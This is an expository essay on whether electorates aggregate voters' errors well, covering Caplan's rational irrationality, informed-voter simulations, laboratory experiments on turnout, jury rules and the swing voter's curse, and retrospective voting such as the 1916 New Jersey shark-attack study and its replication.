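Differences in income, job security and politics don't explain most of the gap between economists' beliefs and the public's. This matters when economists are the yardstick, because they are mostly well paid and have secure jobs, which might make anyone relaxed about foreign competition, and many may share an ideology. Caplan checked for these biases by estimating what ordinary people would believe if they had an economist's education but kept their own income, job security and politics. The estimated beliefs were closer to economists' beliefs than to the public's actual ones. Income hardly predicted people's economic beliefs, whereas education predicted them well.

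This answers the charge that economists are self-interested better than it answers the worry that they learn shared assumptions from one another. The jury theorem doesn't make 250 economists especially reliable, because people who studied the same textbooks don't form their judgments independently. Some disagreements between economists and the public are also partly about values. Schnellenbach and Schubert note that laypeople tend to care more about fairness than efficiency, and criticise a question Caplan cites about whether today's economic problems need a strong government or the free market can handle them. Training in economics can't settle that question. The philosopher Loren Lomasky adds that, after the 2008 financial crisis, the harm from the public's economic mistakes may look small compared with the harm done by experts.

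Caplan's evidence is therefore strongest on questions of cause and effect, such as how a tariff affects prices. It shows convincingly that the public's beliefs differ systematically from the experts', but whether the public is wrong on a given question depends on how good the experts' evidence is.

### Why a shared mistake might last

In most of life, people suffer from their own mistakes, which gives them a reason to correct them. Caplan argues that voters have almost no such reason, because one vote so rarely changes the result of a large election that holding a false belief about trade does the voter practically no harm. People also find some beliefs more pleasant than others, so they hold the ones they like best. Caplan calls this rational irrationality.

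Experiments by the political scientist John Bullock and his colleagues suggest that incentives affect how people answer factual questions about politics. Democrats and Republicans often gave answers that flattered their own party. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. When the researchers also paid people for saying they did not know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

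Bullock and his colleagues interpret much of the gap as cheerleading, in which people support their side by giving answers they know or suspect are wrong. If so, surveys exaggerate how much voters' beliefs differ. Caplan replies in *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*, on his blog Bet On It, that people may sincerely believe their answers but think harder when a mistake costs them money. Either way, he says, elections do not pay voters for being right, so the unpaid answers are a better guide to how people vote. That seems fair if people cheer in the voting booth as they do in surveys, but the experiments did not test this.

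### What would informed voters choose?

Researchers can also look for shared errors without using experts as the standard. They can compare well-informed voters with poorly informed ones who are otherwise similar, and estimate how the electorate would have voted if everyone had been well informed.

In 1996, the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how people would have voted in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. He used surveys in which interviewers had rated how much each respondent seemed to know about politics, and estimated how knowledge was related to voting among people who shared characteristics such as age, sex, race, income and religion. He then assigned each respondent the vote that a fully informed person with the same characteristics would probably have cast.

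The average individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate of what it would be if they were fully informed. If these differences had been random, they would have almost vanished in the totals, but they only shrank. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Cancellation removed at least half of the individual error, but the rest could still decide a close election.

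Scott Althaus applied a similar method to opinions on policy and found that a fully informed public's views would often differ from actual opinion by several percentage points. They would generally be more liberal on social questions such as abortion and more favourable to free markets. The result on markets agrees in direction with Caplan's, but Althaus's method doesn't treat economists as the authority.

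These estimates assume that uninformed people, if they learned more, would think like informed people with the same background. But people who choose to follow politics may also differ in their values or personality, and teaching someone the names of the party leaders would not change those. Some of the estimated effect of information may therefore come from these differences.

### Majorities that do worse than their members

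Elections rarely have a known correct answer, so *The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019) used quiz questions. Condorcet had realised that voters might do worse than chance, and blamed their prejudices. To create such cases without seeking out prejudiced people, Morton and her co-authors drew on earlier studies of cognitive biases and their own tests to find questions that most people get wrong. They mixed these with ordinary questions.

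Each of the 30 questions had two possible answers. In one session, 25 students at the University of Copenhagen answered alone and earned money for their own correct answers. Based on the results, Morton and her co-authors classed 15 questions as easy because at least 60% of these students answered correctly, eight as misleading because no more than 40% did, and seven as hard because the share was close to half.

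About 265 other students voted in groups of five, with new groups for every question. Every member earned 10 Danish kroner, about €1.40, when the majority was right, so they all wanted the majority to be right. They could not talk to each other and did not learn the correct answers until the end. Each student gave an answer and then had a chance to change it.

In the baseline, they saw nothing in between. In the opinions treatment, they learned how many students in the baseline had chosen each answer. In the success treatment, they learned what percentage of the baseline students had been right, but not which answer was right. The table shows how often individual members and majorities were right.

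| Treatment | Easy: members | Easy: majorities | Hard: members | Hard: majorities | Misleading: members | Misleading: majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76% | 87% | 50% | 53% | 36% | 28% |
| Opinions | 89% | 97% | 45% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| Success | 78% | 90% | 49% | 50% | 40% | 29% |

The baseline results are close to what the jury theorem predicts. Five independent voters with the members' average accuracy would produce a correct majority 91% of the time on the easy questions, 50% on the hard ones and 25% on the misleading ones.

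The evidence that voting did harm in the baseline is a little weaker than it looks. The difference between 36% and 28% is only borderline significant (p = 0.06). The students who answered alone for their own money answered about 30% of the misleading questions correctly, almost the same share as the majorities. Over all 30 questions, baseline majorities were right more often than their members (63% against 59%), because more questions were easy than misleading.

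Hearing other people's opinions had a much clearer effect. On misleading questions, it cut the majorities' success rate from 28% to 8%. Following a clear majority is sensible for someone who expects most people to be right, and it helped on the easy questions. But people answering a misleading question don't realize it is misleading. Morton and her co-authors found that hearing others' opinions also made students more confident in their answers to these questions, after allowing for other differences between students.

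Majorities did no better than in the baseline when students were told what share of earlier students had answered correctly. Since there were only two answers, a student who learned that 80% of earlier students had been wrong had good reason to think he had probably made the same mistake, and to switch. If everyone had reasoned this way, most majorities would have been right. Some students did, and 63% of those who changed their answers to misleading questions moved to the right one, compared with 46% in the baseline. But too few students reasoned this way to change many results.

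Overconfidence may be part of the reason. The students who answered alone thought they had got 67% of the questions right but had got 60%. Students who were wrong were at least as confident as those who were right, so letting unsure voters abstain would probably not have helped much.

### Voting for the worse game

Quiz questions are very different from policies. When judging taxes, voters could easily overlook how a policy will change other people's behaviour. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) studied this mistake.

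Pairs of students played one of two games, in which each chose whether to cooperate or defect. The second game was the first with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. These are the points for one player:

| Choices | Original game | Taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
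| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who want points will both defect and get 5 each. In the taxed game, cooperating always earns 1 point more, so both should cooperate and get 8 each. The tax makes every row of the table worse but leaves the players better off, because they move from the bottom row to the top.

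Students behaved much as this predicts. Those who started with the original game and were then randomly assigned their next game cooperated 16% of the time in the original and 92% in the taxed one. But when 528 students at Berkeley and Brown voted on which game to play, 53.6% chose the original.

Barely more than half of the students voted for the original game, but none should have if they had all correctly predicted how people would play. Half of the students who had started with the taxed game also voted to leave it, so habit does not explain the result. On average, students who had started with the original game expected the tax to raise cooperation by only 35 percentage points, but the actual increase was 76. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote for the original game.

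To test whether these expectations caused the votes, Dal Bó and his co-authors ran another experiment with 192 students. Half saw records of past groups that had cooperated equally often in both games, and 76% of these students voted for the original game. The other half saw records of groups that had cooperated far more often in the taxed game, and 42% of these students voted for the original.

Experience also helped. When groups of six voted before every round, support for the original game fell from 51% to 28% over five votes. The share of students who had to play it fell further, from 45% to 10%. Once most voters understood the games, they usually outvoted those who were still mistaken, as the jury theorem predicts.

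Voters seldom get to try two tax systems repeatedly before choosing one. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) tests whether changing a policy's design can win support from voters who misjudge its effects. In the experiment, only 27.5% of participants voted for a similar beneficial tax. The paper also tests "priority policies", whose incentives make the reform attractive even to people who underestimate how much others will change their behaviour. Adding such incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7%, and a policy that relied on them alone got 70%. Most of the increase came from participants with mistaken expectations. Good design can therefore win support for a reform without correcting the voters' shared error, but the designer has to know what the error is.

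### A mistake that helps

A shared mistake can even improve an election if it offsets another problem. In *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015), the other problem is that voters rely too much on their political leanings.

In Levy and Razin's model, voters choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. They lean to one side or the other, but they would all agree on the better policy if they knew the facts. Each voter hears from two sources, which sometimes repeat each other. A rational voter notices the repetition and counts the report once, while a voter with correlation neglect treats it as two separate pieces of evidence and becomes too sure of it.

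Suppose that each report is right 70% of the time, that every voter has heard the same report twice, and that different voters' reports are independent. Out of 100 voters, 30 are moderates, who follow even a single report. Another 45 lean right and 25 lean left, strongly enough to ignore one report but not two. If the left-wing policy is better, the votes for it are as follows:

- Rational voters: 0.7 × 30 moderates + 25 who lean left = 46, so it loses.
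- Voters who count the report twice: 0.7 × 100 = 70, so it wins.

If the right-wing policy is better, it wins either way, with 66 votes or 70. The overconfident voters make worse decisions by their own standards, but their votes carry more information about which policy is better.

Levy and Razin prove that in their model, correlation neglect never makes the result worse if the distribution of voters' leanings is symmetric, or is a symmetric one shifted left or right in a certain regular way. Sometimes it makes the result better. Overconfidence in general does not have this effect. They also consider confirmation bias, in which voters who hear two conflicting reports sometimes misread the second as agreeing with the first. In a symmetric electorate, the resulting changes on the left and right cancel out, so the vote shares are the same as with rational voters.

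The benefit depends on voters having different sources. If all 100 had heard the same wrong report, the 45 who lean right would not have resisted it, and the better policy could have lost by a landslide. Levy and Razin contrast their result with earlier work by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein, in which group members share information before deciding. In that setting, a group that ignores the overlap in its members' information can do worse than one person.

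Moser and Wallmeier (2021), in *Correlation neglect in voting decisions*, tested the idea in an online experiment, with attitudes to risk in place of political leanings. Group members voted for either a fixed payment or a lottery with the same average payout, after receiving signals about which one might carry a bonus or a penalty. Such an experiment can test whether double counting makes people vote more on evidence and less on taste, but not how independent real voters' sources are. People who share newspapers, feeds and friends may be closer to the bad case than the good one.

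### Noise and shared violations

The same arithmetic applies to violations of expected utility theory. When Spicer and his colleagues repeated their questions about gambles, people gave the same answer 80.7% of the time. If each person has a fixed preference and makes random mistakes at the same rate in both directions, that rate is about 11%.

Suppose that 60% of an electorate like this really prefer a safe policy to a risky one. The safe policy gets 89% of their votes and 11% of the others', or

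0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.11 ≈ 58%.

The mistakes shrink the majority by two points but don't reverse it. If 1,001 of these people vote twice on the same question, a majority will almost certainly choose the safe policy both times, although any one of them has about a 19% chance of switching. An electorate can therefore be much more consistent than its members on repeated choices simply because it is large.

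Framing effects do not cancel in this way, and majority voting makes them more predictable. At the rates Kahneman and Tversky found in the disease problem, if one person answers each version, there is a 56% chance that the answers will be the certain option when the question is about saving lives and the gamble when it is about deaths. If 1,001 people vote on each version, the chance that the majorities will choose this way is practically 100%.

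## Do laboratory elections come closer to theory than the voters in them?

An experimenter who runs an election can set what each result is worth to each voter, what it costs to vote and what each voter knows. The experimenter also records every vote and result, and knows which option is better when one is. Researchers can therefore use the same data to measure how far the voters and the elections each depart from a theory, which they can't do with surveys or real ballots.

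The theory in these experiments extends expected utility theory to situations where a voter's best choice depends on what other voters do. It usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which each voter's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's.

### Is it worth voting?

The oldest question is why people vote at all. The economist Anthony Downs raised it in 1957, and Riker, the critic of majority rule, developed the answer with Peter Ordeshook in 1968. In their "calculus of voting", as Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, set it out, a person votes if

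p × B + D ≥ c.

Here p is the chance that the vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the result. B is how much better off the person is if their preferred side wins, c is the cost of voting, and D is any satisfaction from voting itself, such as a sense of duty.

Suppose Jack would pay $1,000 for his candidate to win, and voting takes $5 worth of his time. A million other people vote, and their split is equally likely to fall anywhere from 45–55 to 55–45. They tie about once in 100,000 elections, and a coin toss would have given Jack's candidate half of those, so the chance that his vote changes the result, p, is 1 in 200,000. His vote is therefore worth half a cent to him. He should stay at home unless the result is worth a million dollars to him or he enjoys voting.

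Yet about half or more of American adults vote in presidential elections. A large enough D would explain this, but some value of D could explain almost any level of turnout. A large D also predicts too little variation in turnout, since someone who votes purely out of duty should vote as often in a lopsided race as in a close one.

Universal abstention is not an equilibrium either, because if nobody else voted, Jack could choose the winner by himself. So in the 1980s, game theorists including Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal stopped treating p as a given and calculated it from the voters' own decisions.

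### From nine voters to 51

Early turnout experiments gave every voter the same cost, which often left several equilibria and no definite prediction. In *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) drew a private cost for each voter, which leaves only one equilibrium. They ran elections at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 3, 9, 27 and 51 voters in two parties of unequal size. On a scale where a win is worth 100 points more than a loss and a tie is halfway between, each voter's cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 55 points.

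With 25 voters against 26, for example, equilibrium turnout is about 24%. At that turnout, each voter has about a 26% chance that their side would tie or lose by one without their vote. In either case a vote gains 50 points, so on average it gains 13. People with costs below 13 should vote, and they make up 13/55 of the electorate, or 24%. If turnout were lower, votes would be pivotal more often and more people would vote, while higher turnout would have the opposite effect.

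The table compares predicted and observed turnout. The predictions come from Llavador and Oxoby (2016), in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Their table swaps the labels for close and lopsided elections. The observed figures come from Merlo and Palfrey, which makes it possible to match them to the predictions.

| Party sizes | Smaller party: predicted | Smaller party: observed | Larger party: predicted | Larger party: observed |
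|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 13 and 14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 9 and 18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 25 and 26 | 24% | 39% | 23% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |

As the theory predicts, Levine and Palfrey found that turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the parties were closer in size, and higher in the smaller party. The theory predicts higher turnout in the smaller party because a vote matters only when its side would otherwise tie or lose by one, and the smaller party is in that position more often. The main exception was that turnout in close elections was no lower with 51 voters than with 27.

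The predictions of turnout levels were nearly right with nine voters, but with 51 voters turnout was about 60% higher than predicted. Turnout is itself an aggregate, so aggregate results do not automatically fit a theory well.

The theory predicts winners more accurately than turnout because both parties voted more than predicted, and these errors partly offset each other. With nine voters against 18, turnout was 11 percentage points above the prediction in the smaller party and five points above it in the larger one. If everyone voted independently at the observed rates, the smaller party would win about 25% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 22% at the predicted rates. The same calculation for the other five pairs of party sizes gives differences of no more than about eight points. Upsets and near-ties in the actual elections were also about as common as the theory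 predicts.

In *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the nine-voter elections but asked each voter for the highest cost at which they would vote. The effects of party size and closeness reappeared, but turnout was significantly higher than predicted, even in this small electorate. Voters also reacted strongly to whether a single vote had mattered in earlier rounds, which people already in equilibrium would have no reason to do.

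### Noisy best replies

Levine and Palfrey explain the excess turnout with a quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but they do not always choose the best one. The usual version gives the chance that someone votes as

P(vote) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(c − g))),

where c is the person's cost, g is what a vote can be expected to gain, and λ measures how sharply people respond to the difference. If λ is 0, everyone tosses a coin. As λ grows, the model approaches a Nash equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium because g depends on how often the others vote, mistakes included.

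Merlo and Palfrey fitted the model to these elections and estimated λ at about 4, with payoffs measured in units of the benefit of winning. At that value, someone whose cost of voting exceeds the expected gain by a tenth of the benefit still votes 40% of the time, falling to 17% when the gap is four-tenths.

Mistakes like these raise turnout in large electorates even though people err in both directions. With 51 voters, only those with costs below about 13 points should vote, but costs go up to 55, so far more people can vote by mistake than abstain by mistake. In the three-voter elections, where most people should vote, the same mistakes lower turnout, and Levine and Palfrey did find too little voting there. The fitted model gives average turnout of 44%, 35% and 32% for 9, 27 and 51 voters, and actual turnout was 44%, 34% and 33%.

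In *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, Goeree and Holt (2005) apply the same approach to other games in which each person decides whether to take part, such as running for office or volunteering for a task that only one person needs to do. They find that noise explains many results that had looked like anomalies.

Levine and Palfrey add that the model can account for substantial turnout in very large elections. Suppose that voting costs a hundredth of what winning is worth and that a single vote has no chance of mattering. With λ at 4, people still vote 49% of the time, because the cost is so small beside the benefit that they are nearly indifferent in the model. This solves the puzzle if people decide whether to vote almost at random. But regular voters and regular abstainers are both common, and the formula can explain both only if their voting costs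 are very different.

### When it is better not to vote

Some people abstain even when voting takes no extra effort. In Illinois in 1994, almost a million people voted for governor but skipped a question about the state constitution that was listed first on the same ballot. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used this example in 1996 to introduce the swing voter's curse.

Suppose Kate, Leo and Mia must choose between two policies, and all three want the better one. Only Mia knows which it is. To Kate and Leo, each policy is equally likely to be better. If Kate and Leo both abstain, Mia decides and the group is always right. If Kate guesses and Leo abstains, Kate agrees with Mia half the time, which changes nothing. The other half of the time she causes a tie, and a coin toss then picks the wrong policy in half of those cases, so the group is right only 75% of the time.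 Kate's vote can affect the result only when it is wrong, so she should abstain even though voting is free.

Partisan voters change this. Suppose two more people vote for policy 1 whatever the facts. If Kate and Leo abstain, policy 1 always wins, and the group is right half the time. If they both vote for policy 2, their votes cancel the partisans' votes, Mia's vote decides, and the group is always right. So Kate and Leo should vote for policy 2 even though they have no evidence in its favour.

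### Red balls, yellow balls and computer votes

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested both ideas with 56 Princeton students. In each round, groups of seven had to identify which of two jars their balls came from. Jar 1 held six white balls and two red ones, and jar 2 held six white balls and two yellow ones. Each student privately looked at one ball. A red or yellow ball revealed the jar, but a white ball, which a student saw three times out of four, gave no information. Students then voted for a jar or abstained at no cost. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

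In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar 1. In two sessions the jars were equally likely to be the right one, and in the other two jar 1 had a 5/9 chance. The table shows how often students who had seen a white ball voted for jar 2.

| Computer votes for jar 1 | Equal odds: predicted | Equal odds: observed | Jar 1 likelier: predicted | Jar 1 likelier: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
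| 0 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | 36% | 43% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% | 73% | 58% |

Students who had seen a coloured ball voted for the right jar all 422 times. The uninformed students mostly abstained when the computer did not vote and voted against it when it did, roughly as often as they should have. A simpler theory, in which people vote when they feel confident, fails badly. It implies that uninformed students should never vote for jar 2 and should lean towards jar 1 when it is the likelier one. They did lean towards jar 1 to some extent when the computer did not vote, choosing it 20% of the time, but they chose it only about 5% of the time when the computer voted.

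The election results also broadly followed the theory. Turnout and winning margins both rose with the number of informed voters. The closest elections therefore had the lowest turnout, contrary to the usual idea that rational voters turn out for close races. Students voted somewhat more than predicted in most conditions. Margins were generally wider than predicted when jar 1 was right and narrower than predicted when jar 2 was right. With three or more informed voters, groups were right almost every time, even against four computer votes.

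Groups with a single informed voter did worse. When the jars were equally likely and the computer did not vote, such a group should always have been right, but it was right only 87.5% of the time. Uninformed students in this condition correctly abstained 91% of the time, so the elections fell slightly further short of the theory than the voters did. This happened because any of the six uninformed voters could spoil the result. When jar 1 was right, one stray vote for jar 2 caused a tie, and two outvoted the informed voter. At the students' actual error rates, the group should be wrong about 13% of the time, close to the observed 12.5%.

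### Juries that need every vote

Unanimity rule can magnify individual departures from theory even more. Suppose six jurors each have a private piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Conviction requires all six votes. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other five vote to convict. If those five are voting on their evidence, five pieces point to guilt and one to innocence, and the defendant is 97% likely to be guilty. The juror should therefore vote to convict.

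But if every juror reasons this way and ignores the evidence, a vote to convict reveals nothing about guilt. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 65% of the time, and the jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants. If four votes out of six are enough to convict, jurors can follow their evidence, and the jury convicts only 7% of innocent defendants. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded in 1998 that requiring unanimity, which is meant to protect the innocent, can make them more likely to be convicted.

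*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with juries of three and six. Under unanimity, jurors often voted to convict against their own evidence. *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014) reports that they did so in 30% to 50% of cases. The theory described individual votes well, but the verdicts differed from it in many ways. Most importantly, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which is the opposite of the theory's main conclusion.

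The example of the six jurors shows how this can happen. Under unanimity, if jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 50% of the time instead of 65%, the jury convicts 8% of innocent defendants instead of 19%. The drop is large because all six jurors must vote to convict. If jurors under majority rule mistakenly vote against their evidence 10% of the time, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 7% to 11%, and unanimity becomes the safer rule for the innocent. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a quantal response equilibrium, which allows for such errors.

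*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later jury experiment, found that jurors behaved significantly differently when they voted at the same time than when they voted one after another, although in theory the timing should not matter. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found that letting jurors talk before the vote reduced the differences between voting rules and made juries more accurate.

### Imagining that your vote matters

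In all these examples, a voter has to reason about a situation that may never arise, in which a single vote decides the outcome. Many people find this very hard, even in a much simpler setting.

Suppose a ball is red with a probability of 70% and otherwise blue. You and two computers vote on its colour, and you win a prize if the majority is right. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each independently votes red or blue with equal probability. Your best strategy is always to vote blue, even though red is more likely, because your vote can change the result only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. This makes the majority right 92.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% if you always vote red.

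Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, gave people a problem of this kind, and between 50% and 80% of them voted badly, depending on the feedback they received. People struggled mostly with hypothetical thinking. They could learn much more easily from votes they had seen than from votes they had to imagine. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, reports that neither experience nor hints about the importance of being pivotal removed the mistake.

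The Princeton students may not contradict this. They mostly voted as if they had worked out when their votes would matter, but they could have arrived at the same votes by simpler reasoning. It takes only common sense to leave a decision to people who know more, or to cancel out a biased computer's votes. Ward's dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, reports similarly mixed results. Many subjects coped with several variations on a jury game but largely failed at another, perhaps because it required them to learn something from other jurors' counterintuitive strategies. Votes that match the theory's predictions are therefore weak evidence that people follow its reasoning.

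More recent work suggests that the difficulty is not peculiar to voting. Aina, Amelio and Bruett studied how people change their beliefs in response to hypothetical information, and found that comparing possible signals is harder when some are more informative than others. Esponda and Vespa (2024) study classic anomalies in the laboratory in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore the cases in which their choice makes no difference. The Allais pattern violates this principle because the tickets that pay the same either way affect what people choose. A voter who doesn't set aside the elections that other people will decide makes a closely related mistake.

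### Cheap virtue

Voters may also understand that their votes hardly matter and act on that. Suppose Nora would gain $20 from a proposal she thinks unfair, but the feeling of doing right by voting against it is worth $1 to her. If she alone decided, she would take the $20. But if her vote has less than a 5% chance of deciding the outcome, opposing the proposal costs her less than $1 on average, so she votes against it. An electorate of people like Nora would reject a proposal that each of them would have accepted if deciding alone.

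In 2009, Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni called this a moral bias of large elections and reported experimental evidence consistent with it. Other experiments on the idea have had mixed results. Where the bias occurs, it need not involve a mistake by the voters or the electorate. Each voter maximizes expected utility, which includes the feeling, but the result no longer shows which outcome voters would choose if they were responsible for it.

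### Why the totals sometimes fit better

The results of the jar experiment fit the theory well partly because they are averaged across students. With equal odds and two computer votes, theory predicts that each uninformed student will vote 36% of the time, always for jar 2, and otherwise abstain. In one session, five of the 14 students nearly always abstained in this situation, and another four nearly always voted for jar 2. Neither group mixed voting and abstaining as predicted, but their combined average was not far from the prediction. Battaglini and colleagues could classify 93% of the students in that session by simple patterns like these, but only 50% in one of the sessions where jar 1 was more likely.

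The pooled votes here seem to confirm a theory of individual behaviour that many of the voters did not follow, which is the reverse of the example with Emma, Felix and Gita, whose pooled choices seemed to refute a theory that all three followed. The theory may still be good enough for predicting elections, since a group can behave the same way whether all its members randomize between voting and abstaining or half of them vote and half abstain. But the match is not evidence that errors disappeared, because people who stick to different simple rules are not following the predicted rule with random mistakes.

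Some results are also easy to predict because many different patterns of voting lead to them. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked groups of students to identify which of two states of the world was true, using private signals of unequal reliability. Voting was compulsory, voluntary and free, or voluntary and costly. In theory, people with the weaker signal should sometimes vote against it when voting is compulsory. When voting is voluntary, they should follow their signal if they vote, but abstain more often than people with the stronger one. The students behaved roughly this way, though they voted too often when they had a choice.

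The groups were right 85% to 90% of the time in all three conditions, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The theory had predicted only small differences, so groups could be about as accurate as predicted even though their members voted too often. Accuracy was therefore a much less demanding test of the theory than the individual votes were. In a similar experiment by Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran, poorly informed students sometimes made the opposite mistake and abstained too often.

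Flexible models are a further reason for caution. If a modeller can choose any distribution of errors, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices. The version with a single λ is much more restrictive, but Merlo and Palfrey show that turnout alone still cannot distinguish between very different accounts of why people vote. They fitted four models to Levine and Palfrey's elections, all with noisy choices:

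- In the first, people care only about their own gain.
- In the second, they also care about the other members of their party.
- In the third, they also get some satisfaction from voting itself.
- In the fourth, they follow the rule that would be best for their party if all its members followed it.

All four models reproduced average turnout at each size of electorate to within about two percentage points. To distinguish between them, the researchers treated the highest possible cost of voting as unknown and used each model to estimate it from the votes. The true value was 0.55 of the benefit of winning. The first two models gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.59, and the third gave 0.84, though with a wide margin of error. The fourth gave 5.9, more than ten times the true value.

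The fourth model predicts far too much voting at the real costs, so it matches actual turnout only if the costs are assumed to be far higher. Relying on it would lead to bad advice, because it implies that raising turnout by ten percentage points requires paying each voter 1.43 times the benefit of winning, while the other three models imply 0.13 times.

The ranking of the models changes outside the laboratory. Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro studied local referendums in Texas on the sale of alcohol, where researchers could not observe the true costs of voting. The model in which people care only about their own gain predicted turnout quite well but predicted much closer results than the referendums produced. The model of party-minded voters, which had failed badly in the laboratory, reproduced most features of the data.

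## Do national electorates judge governments sensibly?

Voters seldom find out which policy would have been better, but they can see how things have gone under the current government. In retrospective voting, people support the incumbent after good results and a challenger after bad ones. This could improve government by keeping competent leaders in office, removing incompetent ones, and giving leaders a reason to work for good results.

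Results also depend on luck, so a rational voter should respond to them only as far as they reveal something about the incumbent. Suppose growth averages 2% a year. Differences in incumbents' competence move it with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and luck moves it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The share of any surprise that voters should attribute to competence is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.1.

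If growth is 5%, which is three points above average, the incumbent probably deserves credit for only 0.3 points.

Voters who can identify some of the luck can judge the incumbent more accurately. Suppose a worldwide boom explains two of the three extra points, and the luck that remains after subtracting such booms has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Voters should then attribute half of the remaining point to the incumbent. A rational electorate would pay little attention to booms and slumps that affect every country, and more to how its own country does compared with others. It would still sometimes punish a good government for bad luck, because it can't always distinguish bad luck from bad government.

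### Thermostats and bankers

American voters respond to the economy. The political scientist Gerald Kramer estimated in 1971 that a 10% fall in real income per person would lower the president's party's share of the vote in congressional elections by four or five percentage points.

Electorates also seem to look ahead. In 1992, Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson found that presidential approval followed people's expectations of business conditions over the next year. Once they allowed for these expectations, past conditions and people's own finances did little to predict approval. The three compared the electorate to bankers, who care about prospects, rather than to peasants, who react to how they have fared recently.

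Opinion responds to policy too. Christopher Wlezien argued in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat, which calls for more heat when a room is too cold and less when it is too warm. In his model,

demand for more spending = preferred spending − actual spending.

If preferences stay the same, demand for more spending should fall as spending rises. Wlezien measured demand as the percentage of survey respondents who thought the government spent too little on something, minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. He found the predicted pattern for social programmes and, after allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, for defence.

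The swing during Ronald Reagan's first term was especially large. In early 1981, 51% of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence, and 15% that it spent too much. Defence spending then rose by about 60% in four years, much faster than prices. By early 1985, only 11% thought it was too low and 46% too high, so net demand fell from +36 to −35.

Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson found something similar for domestic policy as a whole in *The Macro Polity* (2002). They used Stimson's index of policy mood, which combines answers to many repeated survey questions into one measure of how much the public wants government to do. Mood tends to move left under Republican presidents and right under Democratic ones, as it should if people react to what each party does in office.

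These findings suggest that electorates notice a good deal, though perhaps only a minority of voters are paying attention and the others' errors cancel out, as in Page and Shapiro's account of the public. The thermostatic model requires voters to notice only the direction of change, so people who wildly overestimate the foreign aid budget can still react sensibly when it increases. The link between economic growth and votes doesn't show whether voters can separate a government's competence from its luck.

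### Sharks in New Jersey

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think voters are bad at telling which hardships a government caused. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they looked for hardships that no president could have caused. Their most famous case is the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), their reply to critics, describes resorts that were three-quarters empty in high season and people who blamed President Woodrow Wilson for not solving the problem.

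Achen and Bartels compared Woodrow Wilson's vote share when he ran for re-election in 1916 with his share in 1912. They estimated that the shark attacks of July 1916 reduced it by about three percentage points in the four counties of the Jersey Shore. In Ocean County, one of the four, his share dropped about 10 points in beach communities compared with places just inland.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, repeated these calculations with different choices about what to include. They also collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. These are some of their estimates:

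| Comparison | Change in incumbent's vote (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Four shore counties, as in the original study | −3.2 | Yes |
| Only the two counties with attacks | −2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties in New Jersey | −2.1 | No |
| Four shore counties, without adjusting for political machines | −2.3 | No |
| Beach towns in Ocean County, as in the original study | −12.8 | Yes |
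| The same, with Seaside Park included | −5.6 | No |
| Beach towns in all four shore counties | +0.4 | No |
| Counties with fatal attacks, whole country, 1872–2012 | −0.5 | No |

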